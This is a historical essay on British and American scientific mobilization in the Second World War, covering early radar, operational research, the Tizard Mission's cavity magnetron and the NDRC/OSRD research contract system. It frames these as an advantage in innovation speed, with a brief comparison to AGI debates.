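# Allied Scientific Mobilization in the Second World War as an Advantage in Producing Innovations

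## Producing innovations as a military advantage

Allied scientific mobilization was the effort by Britain and the United States, between 1935 and 1945, to put civilian scientists to work on military problems and carry their results to the front. In Britain it began with a small committee on air defence under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935. In the United States it began in June 1940, when President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a group of scientists who placed research contracts with universities and firms. The engineer Vannevar Bush headed the NDRC and then the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed it a year later. The two countries developed radar small enough for aircraft, fuzes that burst a shell near its target, radar jammers, homing torpedoes and, through a project that passed to the US Army,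 the atomic bomb.

Few weapons keep their advantage permanently. *Electronics Warfare* (1945), the official American account of radar jamming by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, opens with the remark that "whatever scientists devise, other scientists can to some extent undo." A device or tactic meant to defeat a particular enemy device is a countermeasure, and both sides employed large numbers of people to invent them. This raises the question of whether a side can win by inventing and adapting faster than its enemy, even if no single invention is decisive.

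An embodied advantage lies in one device or weapon and lasts until the enemy copies or counters it. For example, the guided weapons that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War gave them a great edge, but armed forces everywhere now treat such weapons as standard. An innovation-generating advantage lies in producing, fielding and revising devices and methods faster than the enemy. *The Quick and the Dead*, a report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives Ukraine's sea drones as an example. Teams of operators and engineers used data from each engagement to change the drones' hulls, payloads and steering software, and a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water without relying on any one decisive weapon.

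Clark and colleagues go further and claim that a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better equipment and more firepower. They want the Pentagon to change how it buys weapons, but one campaign against one fleet is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The Second World War is a longer test, against two enemies with capable scientists of their own. People who cite the war as a model tend to point to the atomic bomb, where the advantage was embodied in a weapon. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) argue that this is often the wrong example, because fission was one of dozens of programmes that the OSRD ran, and the effort as a whole stood out for its breadth.

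The Allied mobilization now comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because some writers expect AGI to let its owner invent things faster. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* discusses the "wonder-weapons" that others hope or fear AGI might yield. A scenario in Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* instead has the system's owners making a century of scientific progress in several years, which is the same kind of advantage the Allies had, on a far larger scale.

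### The innovation cycle

James Conant, a chemist, Harvard president and senior colleague of Bush, wrote after the war that the basic problem had been to quickly set up organizations connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory with each other and with the battlefront. The innovation cycle represents these connections as a loop that runs from a problem through research, prototype, production, fielding and tactics to feedback from use, which supplies the next problem.

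The American torpedo code-named Fido shows how much can depend on whom the military asks to solve a problem. Fido was designed to be dropped from an aircraft and steer itself towards the noise of a submarine. Scientists at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, had considered such a weapon for fifteen years and insisted that a torpedo made too much noise itself to home on anything else. In that time, nobody with authority had put the question to people who might answer it differently. Captain Louis McKeehan of the Bureau of Ordnance, a reserve officer who directed the physics laboratories at Yale in peacetime, did not believe the Newport scientists. He took the problem to Bell Telephone Laboratories and to a Harvard laboratory for underwater sound, where the team's leader, the young physicist Harvey Brooks, had never worked on a weapon. The NDRC funded the work. According to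 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Military's Role in Stimulating Science and Technology* (2010), Fido entered service seventeen months after the project began.

A prototype is of little use to an army until it is produced in quantity. German jet aircraft were a technical achievement, but according to Military Strategy Magazine, there were too few of them to have much effect on the Allied bomber fleets. The Allies partly made up for slow factories through crash production, building a few sets by hand for the front before regular manufacture could deliver. Model shops made jammers and receivers this way, and aircraft carried them straight to the theatre, often with the inventor on board.

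The users of a new device also need tactics for it. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a historical study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, ranks the German and American prototype radars of 1939 above almost every British set. Britain nevertheless had the only working system of air defence, because it had built the telephone lines, plotting rooms and procedures that turned a radar reading into an order to a fighter squadron. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, draws a similar lesson from British radar and adds that the Royal Air Force did well to accept sets that were good enough and improve them later.

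Armed forces are worst at feedback. In *Military Adaptation in War*, the historian Williamson Murray (2009) found that most military organizations try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting, and change them only after great losses. Sources disagree somewhat about what good feedback is. The Hoover Institution credits the RAF with a fast decision cycle, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Clark and colleagues mean the ability to change equipment and doctrine across a whole force between one engagement and the next. They distinguish this from faster decisions in battle, which help only the unit that makes them, on that day. Their definition fits the innovation cycle better, since most of that cycle happens far from any battle.

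### Speed and breadth

The two measures of how well a side runs this cycle are the time an idea takes to reach the front and the number of ideas in progress at once.

Development times varied widely. Britain began investing in air-defence radar in 1935, and, as Cortes (2026) notes, this gave it an operational system by September 1939, a little over four years later. Fido took seventeen months. In December 1942 the US Army Air Forces ordered that a bomber be fitted with receivers to look for Japanese radar in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, and it was ready to fly there by February 1943.

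The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is the clearest example of the breadth of Allied research. Gross and Sampat count over 2,500 contracts and more than $536 million in spending over its lifetime, on radar, rockets, fuzes, radio, explosives, malaria drugs, penicillin and much other work. Its budget grew from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later.

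The rate at which a side fields new devices depends on how many projects it runs at once and how long each takes. If it has 12 projects in progress, each takes 12 months, and all succeed, it fields one new device a month on average. It can double that rate by halving the time per project or by running 24 projects at once, but the two changes have different military effects.

Suppose a war lasts 24 months. Side A takes three months to bring a device from idea to the front, and Side B takes six. Each side starts its next device on the day the last one enters service. The enemy's response lag, the time from a device's first use to a working countermeasure, is the same against both sides, and a device is useless once the enemy has countered it.

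In a hypothetical 24-month war, side A takes three months to develop each new device and side B takes six. If the enemy needs 24 months to counter a device, A gets 21 useful months from its first device and B gets 18, a difference of three months. If the enemy needs only three months, A has a new device ready each time the old one is countered, and still gets 21 useful months. B fields a device in month 6, loses its benefit in month 9, and has nothing that works until month 12. Over the whole war B gets nine useful months, twelve fewer than A.

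| Side | Useful months if the enemy needs 24 months to respond | Useful months if the enemy needs 3 months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A: three months per device, one project at a time | 21 | 21 |
| B: six months per device, one project at a time | 18 | 9 |
| B with two projects running, staggered by three months | 18 | 18 |

The last row shows the effect of breadth. A slower side can close most of its gap by starting a second team three months after the first, but only if that team can begin before it knows how the enemy will respond. When the next device has to defeat the enemy's latest countermeasure, no team can start early, so only the time per device matters.

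Innovations can also give a military advantage by forcing the enemy to divert engineers to countering them. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reported that Germany put 13 different anti-jamming attachments into service for the gun-laying radars that Allied aircraft were jamming, and had 19 more in development at the end of the war. It said the growth of Allied jamming made the attachments more or less obsolete before they could enter service. According to the Board, an average of half of Germany's engineers in the field, roughly 4,000 people, were working on the problem, compared with about a tenth as many Americans working on countermeasures. The Board was writing on behalf of the agencies that had built the jammers and named no source for the German percentages, so its figures may well overstate the Allied advantage. Even a much smaller diversion would have helped the Allies,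 since those engineers could not work on new radars.

### Pulses, beams and warning receivers

Radar was part of most of the wartime story. A radar set sends out a very short pulse of radio energy and waits for an echo. The time until the echo returns gives the distance. Radio waves travel 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the round trip to an aircraft 1,000 yards away takes about six millionths of a second. To find direction, the set uses an antenna that concentrates the pulse into a beam, like a searchlight. The operator turns the antenna, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target.

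According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, the width of the beam from an antenna of a given size is proportional to the wavelength. The beam's angle in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna one metre across therefore has a beam of about six degrees at a wavelength of 10 cm. At 1.5 metres, about the shortest wavelength that radio engineers had mastered when the war began, the same beam needs an antenna 15 metres across. An aircraft can carry the one-metre antenna but not the 15-metre one. A narrow beam also lets the operator tell apart two targets that lie close together. Engineers understood these advantages of centimetric radar, meaning radar on wavelengths of about 10 cm or less, well before the war. US Army researchers even got centimetric echoes from nearby targets in the early 1930s, but nobody could generate such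 short waves with enough power until British physicists built the cavity magnetron in 1940.

A radar's pulses also reveal its presence. A warning receiver, carried by the ship or aircraft that the radar is meant to detect, picks up the pulses directly. It can detect the radar from much farther away than the radar can detect its target, because the pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way out and the echo weakens by the same factor on its way back. A set that could detect aircraft at 70 miles was easy to pick up at well over 100. Bearings taken from two places then give the radar's position. The American aircraft that searched for German radars around Sicily in 1943 carried a device that lit warning lamps in front of the pilot when a night fighter's radar was tracking them.

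A warning receiver can detect a radar only if it covers the wavelength the radar is using. A receiver built for 1.5 m waves gives no warning of a 10 cm set, so an enemy who moves to a new wavelength makes every such receiver obsolete at once, and the response lag starts again.

### Military research in the mid-1930s

In the mid-1930s, the armed services of Britain and the United States did most military research in their own establishments, which had few links to universities. The US government funded almost no outside research except in agriculture. The First World War had set a limited precedent for using scientists more widely. Physicists had worked on radio and on detecting submarines by sound, and in Britain the physiologist A. V. Hill had led a group that improved anti-aircraft gunnery. But when the American Chemical Society offered its help, the secretary of war replied that the War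 Department already had one chemist and did not need more. Bush, who had built the organization that overshadowed the service laboratories, recalled in 1949 that officers there had treated civilian scientists as "a lower caste of society." The laboratories' record is better than his account suggests. The Naval Research Laboratory first received money specifically for radar, $100,000, in 1935, and by the end of 1936 both it and the Army's Signal Corps Laboratories had detected aircraft by pulse radar.

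The British services also tended to keep scientists at a distance. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, the usual view was that scientists designed a gadget, handed it over and had no further part in its use. Lack of money only partly explains this. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, recalls that the journalist H. N. Brailsford noticed in 1934 that Britain was spending more on defence, in real terms, than it had in the late 1920s. That same year, researchers inside the Air Ministry concluded that they had no hope of stopping enemy bombers without new ideas, and they asked for a committee of outsiders.

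## British scientists and air defence, 1935–1941

According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), a panel of the armed services' own scientific advisers studied anti-aircraft research in 1928. It decided that listening for aircraft was the only method of detecting them with any hope of success, and it stopped work that November. In 1934 Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out that air-raid warning was still primitive, and the ministry's researchers asked for a committee of outsiders. That December the ministry set up the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence, which soon became known by the name of its chairman, Henry Tizard.

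Tizard was head of Imperial College. Two of the other four members also came from universities. A. V. Hill had worked on anti-aircraft gunnery in the First World War, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist, had fought in it as a naval officer. Wimperis and his colleague A. P. Rowe came from the Air Ministry. The committee had no laboratory, but it had direct access to people who controlled money and aircraft. Tizard sat on the ministerial sub-committee that coordinated air defence across the services, and his own committee reported through it. Air staff officers came to the scientists' demonstrations.

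### Daventry and Orfordness

Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the radio department of the National Physical Laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable a bomber or its crew. Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant Arnold Wilkins, who found that no transmitter came near the necessary power. Wilkins knew that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio reception. He calculated that a bomber would reflect enough energy for a receiver to pick up, and Watson-Watt proposed to the committee using radio to detect bombers instead of disabling them.

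Hugh Dowding, then in charge of RAF research, wanted a demonstration before he committed money. Watson-Watt and Wilkins used the existing signal from the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry in the English Midlands. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam while they and Rowe watched a cathode-ray tube in a van some miles away. Their receiver cancelled the signal coming directly from Daventry, so any movement left on the screen came from waves the bomber had reflected. They followed the aircraft for about eight miles.

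The trial showed that an ordinary bomber reflects enough radio energy to be detected at a useful distance, but not that radio could locate one. The BBC transmitter sent out a continuous wave instead of pulses that could be timed, so the screen did not show the bomber's range, direction or height.

That work began in May 1935, when Watson-Watt's small team moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness on the Suffolk coast. The Treasury allowed them £12,300 for the first year, and the only special equipment they needed at the start was four wooden masts 75 feet high. By the end of July, six months after the committee's first meeting, they could detect expected aircraft at up to 39 miles and unknown aircraft at up to 33.

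### Practising interception without radar

At 180 miles an hour a bomber covers 39 miles in 13 minutes. In that time the defenders had to work out where it was going, choose a fighter squadron and tell the pilots where to fly. In 1936 Tizard prompted a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, to begin studying this problem at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London, where they worked on it for eighteen months to two years. The coast had no working chain of radar stations until 1938, when it had only five, so the team simulated the reports that radar would supply and used them to direct real fighters towards aircraft playing the part of bombers.

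Tizard suggested a rule that a controller could apply by eye. The controller drew a line between the fighter and the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from its own end. The RAF called this the "Tizzy angle". The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the third corner together, and a faster fighter gets there first. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees, each flies about 23 miles, in a little under six minutes at 240 miles an hour. When the bomber turned, the controller measured again and radioed a new course.

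Fighter Command adopted the Biggin Hill technique throughout, along with its plotting tables and markers. The method also needed the stations and the fighters, so the Air Ministry history's claim that Biggin Hill "developed the technique that won the Battle of Britain" is overstated. Unusually, though, the RAF worked out the tactics there while engineers were still developing the device. These two stages of the innovation cycle overlapped, so the controllers had a method ready when the stations opened.

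### The origin of operational research

The early stations, called Chain Home, measured distance to within a mile or two, but their bearings were so poor that a plot from a single station could be up to 20 miles out. At Bawdsey Manor, where radar research had moved from Orfordness, a team under E. C. Williams found that the best way to turn these readings into a track was to rely on the ranges. The range from one station places the aircraft somewhere on a circle around it, so the aircraft must be where the circles from two stations cross. The team calculated each station's errors by comparing the plotted tracks of test flights with the real ones. They also found that RAF personnel who had watched a screen for two or three hours a day over six months were better operators than the scientists.

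Williams's team was doing this during the 1938 air exercises, when the term "operational research" (OR) came into use, apparently coined by Rowe, who was by then running Bawdsey. *The Origins of OR*, a bibliography from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, says the term at first meant research to fit the new radar into RAF tactics. By 1941 it covered any scientific help with tactics and planning, whether or not it involved new technology. INFORMS adds that much of the work was data-gathering and basic statistics, and that sophisticated mathematics became the focus only after the war.

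Rowe sent a second team, of three men, into the operations rooms of the fighter groups, where they watched controllers and recommended changes. The RAF adopted most of these at once. In the summer of 1939 Dowding, now head of Fighter Command, asked for scientists to stay permanently at his Stanmore headquarters. By the outbreak of war both teams were there under Harold Larnder, a communications engineer. The Air Ministry history gives three reasons for putting civilians in an operational headquarters: almost nobody outside Bawdsey understood radar, technical officers cared more about the equipment than about the wider consequences of using it, and the scientists could tell their old laboratory what the next sets needed to do.

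From October 1939 the section analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. When mass raids overloaded the reporting system in the late summer of 1940, the section tested radar operators, the tellers who passed on their readings, and plotters to find which of them failed first. A single room at Stanmore had been combining radar reports for most of the country, and the section recommended dividing this work among the regional fighter groups. It also proposed a new control desk for the stations, and the first was ready for trial later that year.

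Some of the section's advice was carried out badly. It persuaded the RAF to give officer rank to the filterers, who combined the reports, because sergeants and corporals lacked the authority to argue with radar stations. But the RAF's selection centre had only a vague idea of what the job required and sent stockbrokers, who were able but unsuited to it. The section then had to help with selection too.

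### Fighters for France, May 1940

The section's best-known calculation concerned fighter strength rather than radar. Fighter Command was already stretched when Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the British official history, counts 51 fighter squadrons at home that spring, against a minimum need of about 52. The French then asked for ten more squadrons while the RAF was losing about three squadrons' worth of fighters every two days.

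Dowding was about to argue against the request before the War Cabinet and asked Larnder whether the scientists could help. By Larnder's account, Williams quickly studied daily losses and replacements, and Larnder graphed the results to show how fast the force would shrink if fighting on a larger scale doubled the losses. Losing three squadrons of 12 aircraft every two days means losing 18 aircraft a day. If, for example, factories and repair shops replaced six of them, the force would shrink by 12 a day. If losses doubled to 36 and replacements stayed at six, it would shrink by 30 a day, two and a half times as fast. When replacements stay fixed, even a small rise in losses speeds up the shrinkage by a larger percentage.

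Dowding took the graphs to the meeting on 15 May. The Cabinet withheld the squadrons that day, sent the equivalent of four the next, and then agreed that six more could fight over France from English bases. A few days later Churchill ruled that no more fighter squadrons should leave the country. Popular accounts simplify these events when they say that the graphs kept the ten squadrons at home and so saved Britain. Over the whole campaign the RAF lost 386 Hurricanes and 67 Spitfires, according to its commentary on Dowding's report, *'Battle of Britain Despatch' by Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding*.

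The scientists also did not change Dowding's mind. His despatch, printed in The Gazette, shows that he had worried about losing Hurricanes in France since the autumn of 1939. By late May, he wrote, he was watching his resources "slipping away like sand in an hour-glass". Larnder's section helped him clearly present a case he already believed. This was useful before a Cabinet under heavy pressure from an ally, but the section's contribution was smaller than in the legend.

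### Blackett's group and the anti-aircraft guns

In August 1940 Blackett joined Anti-Aircraft Command, the Army organization that manned the guns. Its commander, General Frederick Pile, reported in The London Gazette (1947) that he had begun the war with 695 heavy guns, many obsolescent and some on loan from the Navy. Training had been poor, and Pile complained in the same report that night practice was unrealistic because the aircraft flew with their navigation lights on.

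A shell took some 20 seconds to reach a bomber at 20,000 feet, and in that time a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour moved more than a mile. Gunners therefore had to aim ahead of the aircraft, and to work out how far ahead they needed its range, direction and height. By day they could measure these with optical instruments. By night most searchlight crews in 1940 still had to rely on sound locators, according to a wartime report by one anti-aircraft division, reproduced by HyperWar. Sound takes about 18 seconds to travel down from 20,000 feet, so the crews heard the bomber where it had been 18 seconds earlier.

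The Army's early gun-laying (GL) radar gave range and a rough bearing but not elevation, which gunners needed to work out a target's height. When the night raids on London began in September, the Army urgently needed a way to measure elevation. It also needed a way to use the radar readings, because the machines that calculated where to aim were designed for targets tracked by eye. In recollections reprinted in *Studies of War, Nuclear and Conventional*, Blackett (1962) describes how his group worked out methods of plotting the radar data with pencil, paper and range tables, then helped to design simple plotting machines that a workshop could build in a few weeks.

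The group, which the Army nicknamed "Blackett's Circus", consisted of physiologists, physicists, mathematicians, surveyors and others. None was a radio specialist, partly because the radar laboratories had already taken most of the physicists who were. The group's members spent many nights on gun sites during the raids. In one of their first investigations, they measured the aiming errors of well-adjusted radar sets and compared them with the slope and surface of the ground and with nearby objects such as metal huts. They found that the surroundings caused the errors. The ground reflects part of each echo into the aerials, and the elevation reading depends on how the reflected and direct waves combine, so a slope or a hut gives a false height. The Army covered the ground around the receivers with mats of wire netting, which gave every set the same flat, conducting surface.

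Gunners measured their success in "rounds per bird", the number of shells fired for each aircraft destroyed. Histories usually give monthly figures of about 20,000 for September 1940, 4,087 for January 1941 and 2,963 for February. The familiar claim that operational research cut the number from 20,000 to 4,000 attributes the entire decline between September and January to the analysts.

Several other things changed in those months. Starting from the September figure exaggerates the improvement, because Pile had rushed guns to London and ordered them to fire freely at night, partly to hearten the people below, so many shells had no target. Crews who had been poorly trained were now in action almost every night, and more radar was arriving. Sholto Douglas, who succeeded Dowding at Fighter Command, wrote in his report in The London Gazette (1948) that he had judged GL promising for night defence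 when the coastal stations were of little use for it. He also wrote that the guns' performance "quickly improved" early in 1941, and in that passage he mentioned the growing supply of radar equipment but not the analysts.

The count of aircraft shot down was also uncertain. Blackett recalled that coastal batteries once seemed to need only about half as many rounds per aircraft shot down as inland batteries. His group looked for a difference in their methods or equipment and found none. The explanation was that wreckage could be used to check claims made over land but not over the sea.

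The number of rounds fired per bomber claimed can vary widely by chance when the guns claim so few, even if the claims are honest. Douglas reported that the defences claimed 43 night bombers in March 1941, 22 of them shot down by fighters, which leaves at most 21 for the guns. With about 20 expected in a month, chance alone will often move the total by four or five, so a true figure of 4,000 rounds per bomber could easily come out as 3,200 or 5,000. The fall from 20,000 is far too large to be luck, but it had too many causes to credit to one group of people. The mats and plotting methods probably explain a good part of it, because they helped crews get useful readings from sets that had been misleading them. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, with half the batteries left without mats, to measure how much.

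Douglas also doubted whether the ratio was the right measure. He thought much of the guns' value came from their effect on bombers they did not hit, because they turned some back and kept the rest high, where radar could help fighters find them and crews could not bomb at leisure.

### Tizard, Lindemann and the aerial mines

Scientists with access to power still had to decide which ideas deserved the effort, and the Tizard Committee was divided over this within months of starting. In the summer of 1935 Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, joined it at the urging of his friend Winston Churchill, then out of office. Lindemann wanted higher priority for detecting aircraft by their heat and for aerial mines, small bombs on long wires hanging from parachutes that aircraft would drop in the path of a raid. Tizard, Hill and Blackett wanted radar to come first. Lindemann took his complaints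 to Churchill, who sat on the ministerial sub-committee above them. In July 1936 Hill and Blackett resigned, and the Air Minister dissolved the committee and re-formed it that autumn without Lindemann.

Lindemann did not oppose radar, although the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow later made the dispute a story of one man who understood radar and another who nearly lost the war by opposing it. Lindemann wanted to spread effort across more ideas, which is often a sound policy when nobody knows what will work. But radar had already detected aircraft at more than 30 miles, whereas the mines would have to hang no more than 75 feet apart to be sure of catching a bomber with a 75-foot wingspan. A curtain ten miles wide would therefore take about 700 mines, and it would drift with the wind and sink. The aircraft laying it would also need to know where the raid was heading, so the mines depended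 on radar in any case.

Tizard's committee was still considering aerial mines after war broke out, and once Churchill and Lindemann were in power the RAF assigned a flight of aircraft, later a full squadron, to lay them at night. The unit claimed only a handful of bombers before the RAF disbanded it late in 1941. The Navy fitted warships with rockets that carried a similar mine and wire, but these also did little good. The mines took up technicians and aircraft that were also needed for guns and night fighters.

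When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he kept Lindemann as his personal scientific adviser. Tizard had done the most to connect scientists with the RAF, but he lost his place because Lindemann was closer to the prime minister. Tizard's committee held its last regular meetings in June and he resigned, though he led a scientific mission to the United States that autumn. He and Lindemann clashed again in 1942 over bombing.

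### What the scientists believed by 1941

Blackett drew on his experience in a 1941 note, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which the Air Ministry history reprints. He argued that analysts had to work in operations rooms because secrecy kept the evidence of how weapons performed in battle, such as combat reports, signals and track charts, from leaving them. The ablest officers were too busy commanding to analyse this evidence themselves, and few of them had training in probability. He also advised treating a new weapon's first months in service as an extension of its trials, since the services always sent equipment to the front half-tested.

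One of Blackett's examples shows what he meant by training. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but in battle A has two successes and B has four. Blackett pointed to the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly *x* successes in a period as e^(−m) m^x / x!, where *m* is the average number. If the forces used both weapons equally and the department was right, each success had a 60 per cent chance of coming from A, and A would still get two or fewer of the six about 18 per cent of the time. The battle results are therefore too few to overturn the calculation. Blackett thought that without someone to make this kind of check, a command might end up "running the war by gusts of emotion".

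Commanders were coming to agree with him. Douglas insisted that the Stanmore scientists answer to him, although the Air Ministry remained nominally in charge, and other commands adopted the same arrangement. Coastal Command took Blackett as its adviser in March 1941 and formed its own section in June. Bomber Command followed in September, late for the force meant to carry the war to Germany. The RAF had put its scientists on defence first, and Tizard's parallel committee on air offence had started only in 1937.

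The arrangement rested on trust between a few people. Scientists advised and officers decided, so a section could do only what its commander allowed. Some officers never accepted the arrangement. Donald Bennett, who led the RAF's target-marking bombers, complained after the war that scientists formed their opinions first and then set out to prove them. In rules written in 1943, Larnder told his staff to be as blunt as they liked in draft reports for their own command. Many of these reports could go to other commands unchanged. But if a report showed that their own command had been using its equipment badly, they were to rewrite it so that outsiders could not work this out.

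## The research contract and the magnetron, 1940–1943

In June 1940, the month Tizard resigned in London, a group of American scientists gained the kind of access to power that he had just lost. Their leader, Vannevar Bush, was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, and chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which did aircraft research for the government. His allies were Conant of Harvard, MIT president Karl Compton, Bell Telephone Laboratories head Frank Jewett, and Caltech physicist Richard Tolman. They expected the United States to enter the war soon and thought the country was badly short of new weapons.

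The shortage arose because the armed services had asked for too little money, not because Congress had refused it. A history of the National Bureau of Standards from its successor, NIST, records that Congress granted every dollar the services requested for research and development in the decade before the war. Julius Furer, the admiral who coordinated the Navy's research during the war, wrote that very few people in the services had any idea what weapons science had made possible. Owens (1994), in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, thinks Furer exaggerated only slightly.

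On 12 June Bush showed President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for the NDRC, four short paragraphs long. Roosevelt approved it after ten minutes of discussion, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Research Committee*, part of its history of the atomic bomb. The committee was formed on 27 June under the Council of National Defense, a cabinet body that dated from 1916 and had long been inactive. Using the council gave the NDRC legal power to sign contracts and a share of the funds the president controlled, so it did not have to wait for Congress. Bush and his four allies held five of the eight seats, and the commissioner of patents, an Army officer and a Navy officer held the rest.

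The NDRC could take up a problem without waiting for the Army or Navy to ask, which mattered when the services did not know what to ask for. Critics complained that a few scientists had gone around the established channels to get money and authority. Bush later agreed that this "is exactly what it was", but argued that using those channels would have caused delay and might have deprived the committee of its independence. Tizard's committee had needed to persuade an official to pay for research, whereas Bush's could pay for it directly. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the NDRC decided to have universities and firms do the research.

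### Why Britain gave its secrets away

In the summer of 1940 Britain had more good designs than it could manufacture. France had fallen, a German invasion seemed likely, and British factories were full of urgent orders. The United States was neutral but had laboratories and factories to spare. Tizard wanted to use them, and he arranged for Hill to go to Washington first to find out how the Americans would respond. Hill reported that the prospects were good.

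Tizard decided to offer Britain's secrets to the United States without conditions instead of trading them one for one. Churchill and Watson-Watt at first disagreed. The offer would give up Britain's bargaining power, and a leak from a neutral country might help Germany. But a secret device was of little use to Britain if it could not build enough of them, and bargaining over each one would have taken time it might not have had. Churchill eventually approved the mission.

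The most valuable thing the Tizard Mission carried to the United States was the cavity magnetron. Mark Oliphant, a physics professor at Birmingham, had seen another microwave tube, the klystron, at Stanford, but it gave too little power for a radar transmitter. He set John Randall and Harry Boot to work on the problem, and by late February 1940 their magnetron was producing hundreds of watts at a wavelength of about 10 cm.

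Their magnetron was a solid copper block with a large hole through the middle and a ring of smaller holes around it. A narrow slot joined each small hole to the central one. A heated rod ran down the centre and gave off electrons, which a high voltage pulled towards the copper. A magnet bent their paths so that they swept around the central hole past the slots. This set electric currents oscillating around the walls of the small holes, much as air blown across the opening of a whistle makes it sound. The size of the holes fixed the wavelength, and a loop of wire in one of them drew off the power.

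Most magnetrons of the 1930s gave perhaps 10 watts. Engineers at GEC, a British electrical firm, raised the Birmingham tube's output to more than a kilowatt within weeks, and the one sent to America gave about 10 kilowatts, a thousandfold gain. Radar range increased much less, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A thousand times the power multiplies the range by the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6, so a set that could detect a ship at two miles would now detect it at about eleven. Soviet engineers had built a 300-watt magnetron in 1936 but did not publish it until 1940. The British tube had about 33 times its power and would give about 2.4 times the range.

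Tizard flew ahead and met Bush on 31 August. The other six members followed by ship with the documents in a metal deed box. They included the physicist John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, who had worked on radar since Orfordness. The two sides compared radar on 19 September in Washington, at a meeting hosted by Alfred Loomis, a wealthy amateur physicist who chaired the NDRC's Microwave Committee. Both sides were cautious at first. The British described Chain Home, believing the Americans had nothing like it, and learned that the US Navy's CXAM radar was almost the same. The Americans then described an experimental Navy set that worked at 10 cm but had too little transmitter power, which they did not know how to increase. Bowen and Cockcroft showed them the magnetron.

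Bell Laboratories took on copying the magnetron. When its engineers X-rayed the tube, they found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed six. GEC had made twelve prototypes in August, ten with six cavities, one with seven and one with eight, and nobody had found time to change the drawings. The British mission had brought the one with eight. Bell copied the sample instead of the drawing, so American magnetrons had eight cavities while early British ones had six. In early October Bowen showed the Americans in a New Jersey laboratory that the tube worked, and Bell made its first 30 copies that month, about eight months after the first magnetron had run in Birmingham.

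James Phinney Baxter, the OSRD's official historian, called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores." His position gave him a reason to exaggerate its importance, but the Americans at the meeting had already admitted that they were stuck. The Soviet tube suggests that someone in the United States would eventually have found a similar design. The mission saved the Americans that time, which mattered because the weapon's value depended on how long the enemy took to respond.

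In return, Britain gained the use of Bell's and General Electric's skill in building receivers, where the Americans had more to offer. It also gained a large new laboratory for centimetric radar at MIT, paid for by the Americans, and American work on the proximity fuze, which bursts a shell near its target. Britain also wanted the Norden bombsight, a device for aiming bombs from high altitude, but Roosevelt refused to hand it over unless the British could show that Germany already had something similar. The NDRC opened an office in London and the British opened one in Washington, so the exchange continued after the mission went home in the autumn.

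### Choosing problems and people

The NDRC could pay for research but lacked the authority to carry its results through development. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore put it under a new agency, the OSRD, whose director, Bush, reported only to him. The OSRD also had a Committee on Medical Research. Gross and Sampat use the agency's contracts and the histories its leaders wrote to describe how it worked.

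Ideas for weapons came from the Army and Navy, from Allied governments and from the OSRD's own sections, each a small group of specialists in one subject. A section turned an idea into a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and time. The NDRC voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve an urgent request on the spot. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

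In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in proposals. More than thirty committees of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed them and gave each a letter grade. The medical committee usually followed the grades. This kind of peer review was new to government medical funding.

Bush held that a project had to help win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. The OSRD still spent heavily on simpler rockets that troops could soon use. Conant argued that a country had to do its basic research before a crisis, because during one it had time only to apply what it already knew. The OSRD made an exception for fission, where the possible benefit was large enough to justify funding basic physics as well.

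To find contractors, the NDRC spent the summer of 1940 surveying universities for their staff, equipment and current research. Its staff called the list "the Bible". After Pearl Harbor the agency surveyed industrial laboratories in a similar way, hoping that a firm that developed a device could go on to manufacture it. It preferred contractors that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, and it gave little weight to price or to spreading the work around the country. According to Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, its projects involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists by October 1941.

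### The contract

A government buying trucks can specify what it wants, invite bids and refuse to pay for trucks that do not work. Bush explained to Senator Harley Kilgore in December 1945 that he could not buy research this way because neither side knew what the researchers would find, how they would find it or what the work would cost. A research contract therefore could not contain specifications or restrict the methods, and competitive bidding made no sense. The contractor fulfilled the contract by applying skill and equipment to the problem and reporting the results, and the government paid whether or not the contractor solved it.

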